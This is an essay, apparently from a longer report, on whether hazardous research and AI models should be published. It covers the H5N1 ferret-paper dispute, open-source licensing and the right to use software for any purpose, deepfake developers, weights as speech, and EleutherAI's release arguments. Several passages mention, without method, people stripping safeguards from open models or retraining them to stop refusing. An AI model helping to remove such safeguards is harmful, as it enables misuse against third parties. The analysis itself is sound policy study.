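On 31 January the journal *mBio* printed commentaries from both sides. In *Science Should Be in the Public Domain*, Vincent Racaniello (2012), a virologist at Columbia University, wrote that the board's decision was "not based on sound scientific principles" and would make it easier to impose severe restrictions on research. He thought that publishing studies without complete methods and data meant abandoning "a system that brought us to the modern age of medicine" (quoted in CIDRAP's *Experts continue to clash over NSABB recommendation*, 2012). He gave a more practical reason in National Geographic's *Should the new flu stay secret?*, where he said that a scientific paper is supposed to let other people duplicate the findings, so publishing one that doesn't makes no sense. His position is close to Merton's norm, but he defended it by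 pointing to what open publication had done for medicine.

Racaniello also disputed the danger. Doctors see the worst cases, so nobody knew how many mild H5N1 infections had gone uncounted or what the true death rate was. A virus that spreads between ferrets might not spread between people, and it might have become milder while adapting to ferrets. Anyone trying to recreate it would need advanced laboratory skills. These points support his case better than the appeal to openness does, because if they are right, openness has less harm to outweigh. Researchers could also test some of them, for instance by checking people's blood for signs of past infection.

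Other critics objected to withholding anything. John Oxford, a virologist in London, called the redactions "pure censorship" and said that nature was a bigger terrorist than "someone sitting in a cave in Afghanistan". Jean-Claude Manuguerra of the Pasteur Institute asked who would decide which scientists could see the full data. He also doubted that filtering would work, because scientists share information informally.

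Keim, writing for himself in *mBio*, argued that a pandemic combining H5N1's death rate with easy transmission would be so devastating that it "should be prevented at all costs". He thought the useful finding was that the virus could adapt to mammals, and that this could be shared with everyone without the details. The details would add little to preparations in the short term, but they would let someone repeat the work quickly. He also doubted that they would help health officials contain an outbreak, since the 2009 flu pandemic had spread around the world too fast to stop.

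Taken literally, "at all costs" would have ruled out the experiments as well as the papers. In the board's more careful joint statement, members said they had weighed the harms of full publication against the benefits and found the harms greater. Keim also resented being cast as a censor, and told Nature's reporter that "most of what we've done is to push back against harsher regulations".

Some of his colleagues had needed persuading. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist on the board, feared a "slippery slope" but changed his mind when he concluded from the data that the work was too easy to repeat. He did not want "to put a recipe out there". Fouchier disagreed, saying that recreating the virus would take highly skilled people, a very large team and special facilities. Michael Osterholm, a public-health researcher on the board, stressed that nobody could take the papers back after publication,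 which is also true of model weights.

Support for restriction also came from within the flu field. Webster had sat on the panel that asked for this research and called the two manuscripts major contributions, but he thought the journals should not publish the full details. He said the question was "how to preserve scientific openness while minimizing risk to the public". As a leading H5N1 researcher, he had more reason than most to want the data in print, so his view is fairly good evidence that a scientist can sincerely value openness and still accept an exception.

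*Great Expectations*, a philosophical paper on the dispute, argues that scientific freedom alone could not settle it. Researchers already accept that they may not publish patients' identities, even when doing so would advance knowledge. Vetted scientists could confirm the results without everyone else seeing them, and the physicists who built the atomic bomb made rapid progress in secret. But the bomb project could bring its physicists inside a single security system, while the people who monitor bird flu work in many countries under different laws. The paper deliberately sets aside such practical difficulties, which turned out to matter a great deal.

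### Why vetted sharing failed

The board's advice depended on having a way to give the missing details to people who needed them. The US government said in December that it was working on one. The editors of *Science* and *Nature* put off their decisions until they could see it, but the government never delivered it.

On 16 and 17 February 2012, 22 people, most of them academic flu researchers, met at the WHO in Geneva. They read the full and redacted versions of the papers under tight security. They preferred that the papers be published in full, after a review of laboratory safety and an effort to explain the work to the public. They saw no practical way to send the details to laboratories around the world and keep them confidential. Some of them also observed that redaction would hide little, because the teams had used familiar methods and a knowledgeable scientist could work out what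 was missing. Casadevall had treated the ease of the work as a reason to withhold the details, but that argument holds only if the likely attackers know less than the scientists in Geneva did.

When the board met again on 29 March, the NIH director, Francis Collins, told its members that export controls and other countries' freedom-of-information laws made it impossible to set up selective sharing quickly. Selective sharing could also endanger a 2011 international agreement on exchanging flu samples and the benefits of research on them. To officials in countries such as Indonesia, where H5N1 had ruined poultry farmers, redaction looked like Americans keeping useful information to themselves. Kenneth Berns, a board member, said more bluntly in *One Study, Two Paths* that there was no good international mechanism and that "no agency was willing to take it on".

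About five years earlier, the security scholar John Steinbruner and his collaborators had studied a similar scenario and concluded that the government would need a system for sharing such information with a limited set of vetted users. Steinbruner said they told the board this, to no effect. Keim thought that working out how to distribute sensitive information was "not our job". The board had recommended a form of managed access that nobody had built, and was trying to arrange it after the papers were already written.

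### The reversal

With selective sharing ruled out, members could vote only to publish or suppress each paper. On 30 March they voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper, whose virus was less harmful. They voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific corrections.

The authors had explained by then that their viruses did not necessarily kill the ferrets, a point some members had not understood in the autumn. The majority now thought that the papers did not provide information that anyone could soon misuse, because the viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They also thought the data might help officials recognise dangerous strains in the wild. The six dissenters believed that Fouchier's paper was still "immediately and directly enabling" and that surveillance systems could not use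 the data. But even the majority said the paper must not include additional information that would let someone construct a virus with both properties.

Some members disliked how the board had reached its decision. David Relman, a microbiologist who voted against Fouchier's paper, said he had too little time to assess new data that had not been peer-reviewed. Osterholm complained in a letter that the presentations had been one-sided. The NIH ran the board and had also paid for the research, and many members depended on NIH grants. Michael Imperiale, who favoured publishing both papers, admitted that the risk of offending a funder had crossed his mind, though he said he had followed his conscience. Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH institute concerned, called the idea of retaliation "preposterous".

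The vote is a poor measure of how many members thought full publication was best. Keim said that even the 12 who voted for it were uneasy, and that he and several colleagues would still have preferred controlled access. Members voted for full publication partly because they had new information and partly because controlled access, the intermediate option, was no longer available.

On 20 April Collins announced that he and the health secretary agreed with the board. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May and *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June. The Dutch government was conducting its own review, and Fouchier at first said he would send his revision to *Science* without applying for an export permit, according to CIDRAP's *Biosecurity issues* (2012).

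### Preprints, data and code

In 2011, two journals could delay two papers for months. Smith and Sandbrink asked what happens when authors no longer need a journal to publish. They support open science, which they define as practices that make research more reliable and efficient by making its outputs easier to obtain, check and reuse. They expect it to help people deal with biological threats in most cases, but they worry about a small part of biology, such as the engineering of viruses.

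Preprints let authors publish before any editor has seen their work. In one analysis that Smith and Sandbrink cite, only 68% of preprint servers did any screening before posting. The biology server bioRxiv and the medical server medRxiv said they looked for dangerous material, but the moderation policy of arXiv, which also accepts quantitative biology, did not mention security. Smith and Sandbrink knew of at least one paper that appeared on arXiv after bioRxiv had rejected it over public-health concerns. A server's screening can do little if authors can post the same paper on a less strict server, and they have little reason to prefer the stricter one.

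Open data and code can also reduce the skill a reader needs to misuse research. Detailed protocols supply practical knowledge that papers usually leave out. Large datasets on how mutations affect a virus help people design vaccines but could also guide someone who wants to make the virus more dangerous. Other people can run or adapt published code without having to write it themselves.

Smith and Sandbrink suggested keeping the riskiest data and code in repositories with controlled access, modeled on existing databases of patient records that researchers can use only after checks on who they are and what they plan to do. They also suggested services that answer queries without releasing the underlying data or code, citing OpenAI, which had at first limited access to its GPT-3 language model while it assessed the risks. By 2022, biosecurity researchers and AI companies were thus borrowing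 ideas from each other.

Smith and Sandbrink also wanted scrutiny to begin earlier. Scientists who preregister a study file their plan before starting, so a biosecurity expert could review it before there are any results to suppress. Earlier review would avoid the kind of debate Relman had complained of in 2012, held "at the eleventh hour and fifty-ninth minute". But preregistration was designed for testing hypotheses, and the most worrying biology is usually exploratory. They saw problems with controlled access too. Judging applicants by their institution's record could shut out scientists at less established ones, and researchers with sloppy or invented data might claim a security risk to avoid showing it.

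Some scientists have since limited access to hazardous protein-design results to vetted people, and others have proposed sorting biological data into tiers by risk. Zhang (2026), in *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern*, proposes eleven measures that a country could adopt in three phases. National oversight and the screening of research at institutions come first. Safeguards on communicating findings come in the last phase, more than three years after the start, and Zhang rates them among the measures with the least direct evidence.

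### Much review, few refusals

The H5N1 dispute made it normal to ask whether a biological finding is safe to publish. On 29 March 2012, the US government told agencies to review the research they funded on 15 pathogens and toxins. An agency that found a serious risk could ask for changes to an experiment, request voluntary redaction, classify the work or stop funding it. *Science*, the Nature group and the American Society for Microbiology adopted their own review policies. In 2022 the WHO published a framework for governing such research, though no country has to follow it.

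The rules still have large gaps. Morse points out that the American rules cover only government-funded research, which now accounts for less than half of life sciences funding. A drug company, for example, paid for scientists to construct horsepox, a relative of smallpox, in a laboratory. The US government drew up a broader policy in 2024, but an executive order superseded it, and in late July 2026 officials were still working on a replacement.

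Suppression has been much rarer than review. The board's most famous attempt lasted about four months and ended with both papers in print. In 2014, though, editors and authors left out genetic information about a new botulinum toxin after consulting the US government, which Smith and Sandbrink cite as an example of journals acting on such risks. Public cases like this don't include everything that goes unpublished. medRxiv used to decline work on pathogens that could cause a pandemic, but it made an exception for the COVID-19 virus so that information about new variants would spread quickly. Some scientists may also drop a project or never submit a paper, and nobody counts those decisions.

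Refusals may be rare because few findings are dangerous, or because few people check. Morse cites a 2011 survey of 155 journals that partly supports the second explanation. Only 12 had a written policy on dual-use research, and only nine reported having reviewed any in the previous five years. Biology therefore offers a well-established precedent for an AI laboratory that reviews hazards before releasing a model, but very few precedents for one that intends to withhold a finished result permanently.

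## The view that tools should be free for any use

Before a finding is published, biosecurity reviewers ask what readers might do with it. Many programmers think nobody should ask a tool's users what they might do with the tool. They argue that people should control the tools they depend on, that people could never all agree on a list of forbidden uses, and that whoever does harm is to blame for it.

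### The case for freedom 0

In *Free Software Is Even More Important Now*, Stallman argues that if users do not control a program, its developer controls them through it. He expects developers to abuse that power, and points to a catalogue that listed about 600 malicious functions in April 2023, mostly in proprietary programs. He thinks the same reasoning covers recipes, circuit diagrams and patterns for 3D printers, because people also use them for practical jobs. Model weights would seem to qualify for the same reason.

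Freedom 0, the freedom to run a program for any purpose, follows fairly directly. Stallman's *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them* also gives practical reasons for refusing exceptions. Banning fraud in a licence would add nothing, because fraud is already a crime. A ban on torture would fail because licences depend on the state for enforcement, and a state that tortures people will find a legal excuse. People disagree about whether many other activities are wrong. The animal-rights group PETA proposed a licence forbidding any use that causes pain to vertebrates, whereas Stallman supports medical experiments on animals. He isn't a pacifist either, and has encouraged armies to adopt free software so that they can check it for back doors.

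If every developer could ban certain uses of their software, an operating system built from hundreds of components might carry hundreds of bans. Users would have to check them all before each task, and Stallman expects that most would switch to proprietary software. He also thinks such bans are wrong in principle. He argues that a pen maker has no right to control what customers write, even though some people will use pens to write terrible things, including orders to torture a dissident. The Open Source Initiative similarly tells developers who want to stop "evil people" from using their programs that "giving everyone freedom means giving evil people freedom, too."

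In one respect the argument is stronger for AI than for pens. Hundreds of millions of people use a handful of chatbots for all sorts of writing and reasoning, so a company that sets the terms of use has far more power than any pen maker. According to Slashdot, the Free Software Foundation, which Stallman founded, objected in January 2025 that Meta was using its licence for Llama 3.1 to claim powers that only elected lawmakers should exercise.

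Stallman says developers have no obligation to write features that lend themselves to activities they disapprove of. He also says that someone who writes a program and keeps it private misses a chance to do good but wrongs nobody, which is milder than his 1985 attack on hoarding. But he considers services that do people's computing on a company's server as unjust as nonfree programs. On his account, a laboratory that keeps a model private does no wrong, while one that lets vetted defenders use it through a service does. That is an odd ranking for a model such as Claude Mythos Preview, because software maintainers who get only a service are still better off than those who get nothing.

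### Eleven interviews about deepfakes

Widder, Nafus and colleagues studied how working developers use these arguments in *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (2022). They interviewed eleven members of a project that makes open-source software for creating deepfakes, videos that replace one person's likeness with another's. They chose deepfakes as an extreme case. A 2019 study had found that 96% of deepfakes online were pornography made without consent.

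The project began with an algorithm an anonymous user had posted on Reddit. Its current leaders rewrote the code and released it under the GNU General Public License, which lets people use a program for anything and requires any modified versions they distribute to carry the same terms. David Widder, the first author, got the leaders' permission to recruit and wrote an invitation with them, which one leader posted on the project's chat server. All eleven interviewees were men, mostly from the United States and Europe, and had typically worked with the project for two years. They included developers, moderators, hobbyists and people who made deepfakes for a living.

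Interviewees treated freedom 0 as a given. One leader said that the software had no restrictions on use and "we can't do anything about that", although he had helped choose the licence. By then he effectively couldn't reverse that choice, because changing the licence would have required the consent of many anonymous contributors. A moderator thought that giving up open source would "kill the project" by driving away volunteers. GitHub's guide to choosing a licence also encourages this norm by pointing only to licences that protect freedom 0.

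Many also thought deepfakes were inevitable. They argued that stopping work would only delay them, since the original algorithm had already spread and rival projects existed. "This genie's out of the bottle," one said. Others called the software a neutral tool and compared themselves to paint makers, or to the makers of Photoshop, whom nobody blames for a faked picture. Some even argued that spreading deepfakes would protect the public. A leader called this "inoculation" because people who see enough satirical fakes would learn not to trust every video.

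The members still opposed misuse, publishing a statement against unethical uses and banning people who asked for help with pornography. Even discussing such material on the chat server brought an immediate ban. "Best we can do is say, we refuse to support you," one leader said. The ban on requests covered consensual pornography too, because another leader did not want to work out who had consented. But these rules affected only people who asked for help. One leader sometimes learned from crash reports that people were making pornography with the software, and he used the reports to fix bugs anyway.

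Their motives were mixed. Several spoke of consent and of what they could show their families. But one leader said the public statements were a response to Google removing the project from its search results and GitHub putting it behind a login page. Another said he wouldn't feel particularly bad about a misuse he disagreed with, but it would bother him if a viral video carried the project's name.

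Widder and colleagues warn that what people say in interviews may explain little about what they do, and that open-source communities differ too much for the results to generalise easily. The researchers picked this project because it was unusually willing to discuss ethics. A project leader posted the interview invitation, so the volunteers were probably on good terms with the leadership. None of the volunteers was deciding whether to release a model that could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The interviews show how these arguments fit together in practice, but not how common they are among AI researchers.

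### Testing the arguments

User control has real benefits. One interviewee described a closed-source deepfake app in which somebody had hidden a cryptocurrency miner, which is harder to do when everyone can read the code. Widder and colleagues argue that openness helps with harms from how people build a program, such as malware or bias, because outsiders can find the fault and see who wrote it. It doesn't help in the same way with harms from how people use a program that works as intended. Stallman's argument concerns the power developers have over users, but a woman whose face somebody puts into a pornographic video is neither a developer nor a user. His argument doesn't explain why the user's control should matter more than her protection.

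The interviews partly support the claim that people can't agree on which uses to forbid. Many interviewees placed great value on consent, yet some thought it acceptable to make pornography of a person without consent if nobody shared it. But people can still agree about a few uses. Hardly anyone defends releasing a lethal virus, and a short list of such acts would not create the tangle of bans that Stallman fears. He could reply that these acts are already crimes, so listing them in a licence achieves nothing. That is a good argument against licence clauses, but it doesn't justify giving everyone the means to commit the crimes.

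The comparison with paint shows who deserves punishment. A developer deciding on a release also needs to know how much harm is likely, because convicting the attacker repairs very little after an attack that kills thousands of people. The tool's design also affects what people do with it. In *Episode 4* of the Open Source Initiative's podcast on AI, Widder pointed out that you can throw a gun like a frisbee, but it makes a bad frisbee. Stallman partly accepts this when he says that developers determine what their software can do by choosing its features. Developers of language models have less choice over what their models can do, because a model that is good at coding is also good at writing exploits, though they can train it to refuse certain requests.

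Many interviewees saw "no point" in building restrictions into open software, because anyone could remove them. But some conceded that most users would find this difficult. One said that people who want to make abusive pornography usually care about the result, not how the software works, so a built-in restriction "would stop a lot of people already", though very good programmers would remove it. Widder told the podcast that such a restriction is a "speed bump", and that preventing even 10% of harmful uses would matter a great deal to the women concerned. These points seriously weaken the claim that restrictions are pointless, which assumes that a safeguard must stop everyone to be worth having.

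One of the project's leaders raised a better objection to adding filters, predicting that somebody would publish a copy without them and users would move to it, away from the project's rules and moderators. The same could happen with an AI model, since only one skilled person has to remove the safeguards and post the result for unskilled people to download. How much a restriction helps depends on how soon an unrestricted copy appears and how easily people find it. Widder and colleagues did not measure this and suggested that researchers study it. Restrictions that only delay misuse also help less against the gravest threats than against casual abuse, because a single determined group could do enormous damage.

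The inoculation argument applies at most to deception. Familiarity with fakes might make people more careful about a forged speech, though it could also make them doubt real videos, as one interviewee feared. It does little for someone humiliated by a video that everyone knows is fake. The argument also does not extend to dangerous capabilities, because knowing that a model can write exploits does not fix anyone's software. The claim of inevitability is a prediction, and if stopping work would at least delay misuse, as the interviewees said, defenders might be able to use the time.

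### Licences that forbid harmful uses

Some open-source developers reject freedom 0. *I don't want my software to kill people* argues that authors who give their work away should be able to restrict its use, and that there is "nothing good and principled" about having to accept that someone might use it to kill. The Ethical Source Movement writes licences that do this. Some bar companies that overwork their developers, and others bar uses that violate human rights or help extract fossil fuels. Coraline Ada Ehmke, one of the movement's leaders, based her talk *Four Reasons Not to Care About Ethics in Open Source* on the deepfake interviews. In it, she asks whether the developers' justifications are "comforting fictions".

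In Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open-source project from being used for evil?* (2022), Widder raised with Ehmke the obvious objection that anonymous people making abusive pornography will not care what a licence says. Ehmke answered that misuse by companies may be a more pressing concern, and that companies and their lawyers care very much what a licence says. Widder's own experience with lawyers at technology companies supported this. A licence may thus restrain an organisation with a legal department and a reputation to lose, but not a criminal.

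AI developers took up the idea of restricting use in 2022, when BigScience, an open research collaboration, wrote a "responsible AI licence", or RAIL, for its multilingual language model BLOOM. The licence lets people share and adapt the model but forbids a list of uses. *From RAIL to Open RAIL* explains that these restrictions also apply to modified versions of the model, but not to the underlying source code, which was already open source. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, BigScience compiled the list from sources including participants' opinions, scientific evidence and the European Union's planned AI Act. When BigScience invited comments, somebody raised "a serious concern" about the clause on generating and spreading content (*Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*).

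OpenRAIL-M, a version for use with any AI model, followed in August 2022. It requires anyone who passes a model on to impose the same restrictions as an enforceable term. In *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023), Kyle Mitchell examined the licence's wording and thought it could have done more. Its omissions left him wondering how far it was meant to express ethical concern instead of "really going after unethical uses". *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) supports such licences but argues that developers need better ways to find out whether users obey them.

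In April 2026 the Free Software Foundation called "Responsible AI" licences, which restrict harmful uses, nonfree and unethical. Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* quotes its reasons. The licences do not require developers to provide the training data, the trained model or the source code, so a developer can forbid surveillance and still keep users dependent. The Foundation also thinks that more free software would lead people to build tools that "do not pose moral dangers". That may be true of tools that spy on their users, but it is much less plausible for a model that helps someone break into other people's computers, because the danger then comes from the user.

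In 2024 the Foundation said there can be valid moral reasons to withhold training data such as medical records, although it would still call the resulting system nonfree (*FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition*). If patients' privacy can justify withholding data, the safety of people whom a model might help someone attack could presumably sometimes justify withholding weights. The Foundation could call such a model nonfree and still say that withholding it is right.

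Use restrictions matter most where the law doesn't already prohibit a use. The RAIL licences' examples of harmful applications include surveillance and crime prediction, which are legal in many places and which companies and governments openly carry out. People also disagree about these uses, so Stallman's objection applies fully to them. A clause against biological weapons would be far less controversial but would add almost nothing to criminal law. Supporters of freedom 0 are therefore mostly right that licences are a poor way to control dangerous capabilities. But their objections to licence clauses don't show that a developer should leave out safeguards or publish the weights.

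The disagreement may also reflect different communities. The software company Sonar said that leaders and funders of traditional open source often oppose limits on use, while AI practitioners were asking for ethical restrictions and promoting them. This is one company's impression, not a survey, but it suggests that people can work with open models without adopting freedom 0, the principle that users may run software for any purpose.

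### What the Open Source AI Definition requires

In October 2024, the Open Source Initiative released version 1.0 of the Open Source AI Definition to set out how its rules apply to AI. The definition requires an open source AI system to let anyone use it for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it for any purpose, and share it. A footnote cites the Free Software Definition as the source of these freedoms.

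To make the freedoms usable, developers must provide three things:

- The model's parameters, such as its weights.
- The complete code used to train and run the system.
- Information about the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

Developers of open source AI do not have to publish all the data. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the organization wanted open source AI to exist in fields such as medicine, where the law may forbid sharing records.

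Under the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, developers may require people to release modified versions under the same terms, but may not forbid any use. In the Initiative's trial reviews, models such as EleutherAI's Pythia and the Allen Institute's OLMo passed. Llama 2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked required components, had incompatible legal terms, or both. BLOOM would probably have passed if it had changed its licence. The right to modify a system explicitly includes changing its output, so a licence that met the definition could not forbid people from training a model to stop refusing requests.

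The Definition contains no safety requirement. The Initiative says that the Definition puts up no barriers to responsible development and that such questions belong to "a separate conversation". That holds for developers who test a model or train it to refuse, but not fully for those who think responsible release includes forbidding some uses, because the Definition doesn't let them call such a model open source. Still, it doesn't require anyone to release anything. *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2025) argues that the Definition needs supplementing, partly because misuse is a central risk of open models and a less common concern with ordinary software.

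### Whether published weights are protected speech

Some defenders of open models appeal to the law instead of the user's freedom. In Open Future's *Code is speech, and speech is free* (2023), Zuzanna Warso argued that if publishing weights is speech, a government needs a strong justification to forbid it, whatever users do afterwards. Models encode knowledge from their training data, so in her view they communicate ideas. American law protects computer code under the First Amendment, and the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to share research results. Warso accepted that governments can limit these freedoms, but only in proportion to the harm they want to prevent. She compared an open model to a book on setting up a biology laboratory, which nobody should ban even though a few readers might misuse it.

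Proportionality is the strongest part of this argument because what counts as proportionate can change with the evidence. Warso wrote that fears of catastrophe rested mainly on speculation, which was a fair objection to strict laws in 2023. The objection is weaker for cyberattacks now that Mythos Preview has written working exploits.

The Center for Democracy and Technology (2024), a digital-rights group, likewise told the US government that it might have to tailor its policy on open models to the First Amendment. In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein disagreed with the wider claim that weights are speech. His main reason is that people read source code, as the judges in *Bernstein* stressed, whereas weights mainly tell a machine what to do. He borrowed an example from another law professor, Orin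 Kerr, that a padlock is not speech even though handing it to someone may be the best way to explain how it works.

Even if weights were speech, a government could sometimes restrict them. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against distributing it. Rozenshtein concedes that a ban on weights might violate users' rights if it kept them from using models at all, much as a ban on selling a video game would. But most people use models through services and don't need the weights. Stallman would not accept a service as a substitute, though his objection is about control, not speech.

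Alec Muffett called Rozenshtein's article "poppycock" and predicted that people would print weights on T-shirts by 2026. The joke recalls the printed edition of PGP's source code. But a model with one billion weights would fill a million pages at a thousand numbers per page, which lends some support to Rozenshtein's point that weights are not meant to be read.

Courts could still object to limits on open release. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) support legal limits on dangerous AI and think that the First Amendment likely protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Yet they describe limits on open release as an administrative prior restraint, which American courts distrust, and consider classifying AI research an even clearer case. This suggests that a government would find it easier to keep weights private than to stop researchers from publishing a method. The policy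 writer Dean Ball, quoted in Zvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, wants courts to protect the creation and use of frontier AI as expression, but says that its defenders need a better argument than "code is speech".

Winning in court would not settle what a laboratory should do, because the First Amendment limits what the government may forbid but does not require anyone to publish. It also leaves private companies free to set their own rules, as Google and GitHub did when they made the deepfake project harder to find.

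## The view that openness makes technology safer

People who defend open release on grounds of users' freedom or free speech can accept that it may do some harm. Many security researchers go further and argue that openness reduces harm, because people who can examine a system will find its weaknesses and get them fixed. If the same is true of AI models, a laboratory that cares about safety has a reason to publish them. The argument comes from cryptography and computer security, and AI researchers had borrowed it by 2019.

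### From secret codes to software flaws

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs set six requirements for a military cipher in *La cryptographie militaire*. The second, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, was that a cipher must remain secure even if an enemy steals the system. Only the key has to stay secret, and users must be able to change it easily. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) draws the wider lesson that any secret is a point where security can fail, so designers should rely on few secrets and make them easy to replace.

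Kerckhoffs told designers to assume that the enemy has the design, which is different from telling them to publish it. The reason to publish is that outsiders may notice mistakes the designers missed. The slogan "security through obscurity is not security" covers both ideas, so it can make Kerckhoffs's principle look like a stronger case for publishing than it is.

People had a better reason to publish flaws in software. In the early 1990s CERT/CC, a government-funded centre at Carnegie Mellon University, issued official warnings about flaws, but these could be vague and incomplete. A mailing list called Zardoz had given approved system administrators more detail, but hackers passed its posts around anyway. On 5 November 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a mailing list where anyone could post details of a flaw without waiting for an intermediary. According to Goerzen and Coleman's *From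 subversives to CEOs*, Bugtraq became a centre of the full disclosure movement, whose supporters wanted to publish full details of flaws immediately, even if no fix existed.

Publishing a flaw can lead to its repair in two ways. Administrators learn about attacks that criminals may already be using, and can check and protect their own machines. Publicity also embarrasses the company that sold the software. In March 1997 the programmer Jeremy Allison released a tool that extracted scrambled passwords from Windows NT, which Microsoft was selling as a secure system. Microsoft denied that this was a security flaw. In 2002, after years of criticism from hackers, Bill Gates made security the company's highest priority, and Microsoft began hiring some of its critics.

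Goerzen and Coleman give the hackers' campaign much of the credit. Their history draws on dozens of interviews, many with people who have reason to be proud of that campaign. Gates also spoke soon after a series of destructive computer worms (programs that spread between machines by themselves), which may have done as much to change his mind.

Microsoft blamed those worms partly on full disclosure. In October 2001 Scott Culp, who managed the company's security response centre, wrote in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (Culp, 2001) that five of them had caused billions of dollars of damage in a year, and that security researchers had supplied the "blueprints". He had good evidence for this. In a passage quoted by The Register (2001), he pointed out that the worms used techniques researchers had published, and in some cases identical exploit code and even file names. The security writer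 Bruce Schneier (2001) replied that Microsoft was leading an effort to restrict the flow of information about flaws. Microsoft did stand to gain from less publicity. Still, the copied code shows that publication saved the people who wrote the worms some work, though they might have managed without it.

CERT/CC had already adopted a compromise. According to Government Technology, it announced in October 2000 that it would publish most flaws 45 days after receiving a report, even if nobody had written a patch, but would keep withholding exploits. Shawn Hernan, who led its vulnerability team, said the date could move if attackers were already using a flaw or the threat was especially serious. The policy still had almost the same wording in 2026.

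Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher who finds a software flaw warns the vendor first and publishes later. The vendor gets time to write a patch before attackers read about the flaw, but it cannot bury the report, because publication will follow whether it acts or not. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes this as common practice among people who find software flaws. A few still want immediate publication, known as full disclosure, and when new owners revived Bugtraq in August 2026, the hacker Jeff Moss asked its members about the choice between full and coordinated disclosure.

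### EleutherAI's case for releasing a language model

In February 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. It called its plan "an experiment in responsible disclosure", using an older computer security term for coordinated disclosure. Shevlane and Dafoe found that OpenAI's critics also drew on computer security. Aaron Gokaslan, one of two master's students who replicated GPT-2, objected that security researchers often delay publication by only about a month, while OpenAI was taking several.

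Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI by arguing that such models were not dangerous. When he later defended publishing his own team's model, he said that they were dangerous and that this was a reason for openness, as in security research. He may have learned something in between, but he favoured openness both times for opposite reasons, which suggests that he was using the comparison with security to support a view he already held.

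EleutherAI made the argument most fully. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao started the group in July 2020 as a chat server for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3, which OpenAI offered only through a service. They first called it LibreAI, then renamed it after the Greek word for liberty. Its members readily cited older movements. In a post on its first anniversary, EleutherAI called itself a "cypherpunk-esque experiment", and the mathematician Stella Biderman described herself as a hacker in the original sense, someone who enjoys finding clever ways around the limits of software. In *EleutherAI*, Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) compared the group's practice of doing research in public to the way programmers built Linux, and repeated the open-source saying that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow".

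EleutherAI published its GPT-Neo models in March 2021 and the larger GPT-J that June. It defended these releases in the post *Why Release a Large Language Model?*, which InfoQ's *EleutherAI Open-Sources Six Billion Parameter GPT-3 Clone GPT-J* (2021) credits to Leahy. He has since changed his view.

In its post, EleutherAI first argued that safety researchers who study how a model works inside need the model itself, and that some abilities appear only in large models. It thought the first AI to transform society might be a scaled-up version of existing models, so it wanted researchers with little money to start work before such models became truly dangerous. As evidence that they were not yet dangerous, it pointed out that GPT-3 existed and no malicious AI had taken over. That is fair evidence about what GPT-3 would do by itself, but weaker evidence about misuse, because OpenAI still controlled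 who could use GPT-3 and how.

EleutherAI limited this argument by saying it would not release a model of truly unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights), because "no one could know what such a system might be capable of". A model that large would be more than 5,000 times the size of GPT-3. EleutherAI was therefore defending the release of models much like those that already existed. Its reasoning counts against publishing a model that is well ahead of all the others, as Claude Mythos Preview seemed to be at hacking in April 2026. Defining the limit by size made sense in 2021, when larger models were the main source of new abilities, but a developer applying it now would do better to consider what the model can do.

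EleutherAI also argued that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 came when OpenAI published the paper, because it showed how simple the model was. Anyone with enough money could then build a similar one, and several organisations were doing so. EleutherAI expected the most dangerous 1% of actors to cause more than 99% of the harm, and thought trying to keep the technology from them was futile. Leahy told VentureBeat that convincing digital content would keep getting cheaper "whether we release a model or not".

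This was a reasonable view of GPT-3, but it depends on dangerous actors being able to build a model themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that publication most helps people who can use research but could not have produced it. A government may not need that help, but many less capable groups do. EleutherAI anticipated this objection, arguing that if volunteers could build such a model with donated computing power, almost anyone could. But companies chose to lend these volunteers their hardware, and the largest model the group lists in its own history, GPT-NeoX-20B, has about a ninth as many parameters as GPT-3. The argument is also awkward for people who value open science, because if a paper does nearly all the damage, the next laboratory with a dangerous method should think hard before publishing one.

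The post's last argument was that secrecy does not provide security. EleutherAI called language models a "Photoshop for text", one of many tools for deceiving people that society would have to learn to resist. It dismissed much of the alarm as security theatre, saying that a company could sell access through a service and claim credit for safety while troll farms and recommendation algorithms kept doing more serious harm.

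Kerckhoffs's principle supports part of this view. Model weights are a poor secret by that standard, because they are expensive to replace and one leak exposes them permanently. Banks and hospitals should therefore plan for attackers who have a powerful model. But the principle is about how to design defences, and it doesn't justify giving attackers a model. Keeping the weights secret may give banks and hospitals more time to prepare.

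EleutherAI has never claimed that everything should be public. Phang and colleagues listed dual-use research among the drawbacks of working in the open. They wrote that the group considered major model releases carefully but could not check every conversation on a public server, so it relied on members to share information responsibly.

### What researchers have done with open models

By late 2023 Biderman was EleutherAI's executive director. In *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, she told the US Senate's AI Insight Forum that closed models are unsafe and that their dangers are only hidden. In her view, the filters on popular commercial models were "much better at making models look safe than actually be safe". She said that companies regularly suspended the accounts of researchers who tested the limits of their models, and she didn't want society to depend on auditors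 the companies had approved.

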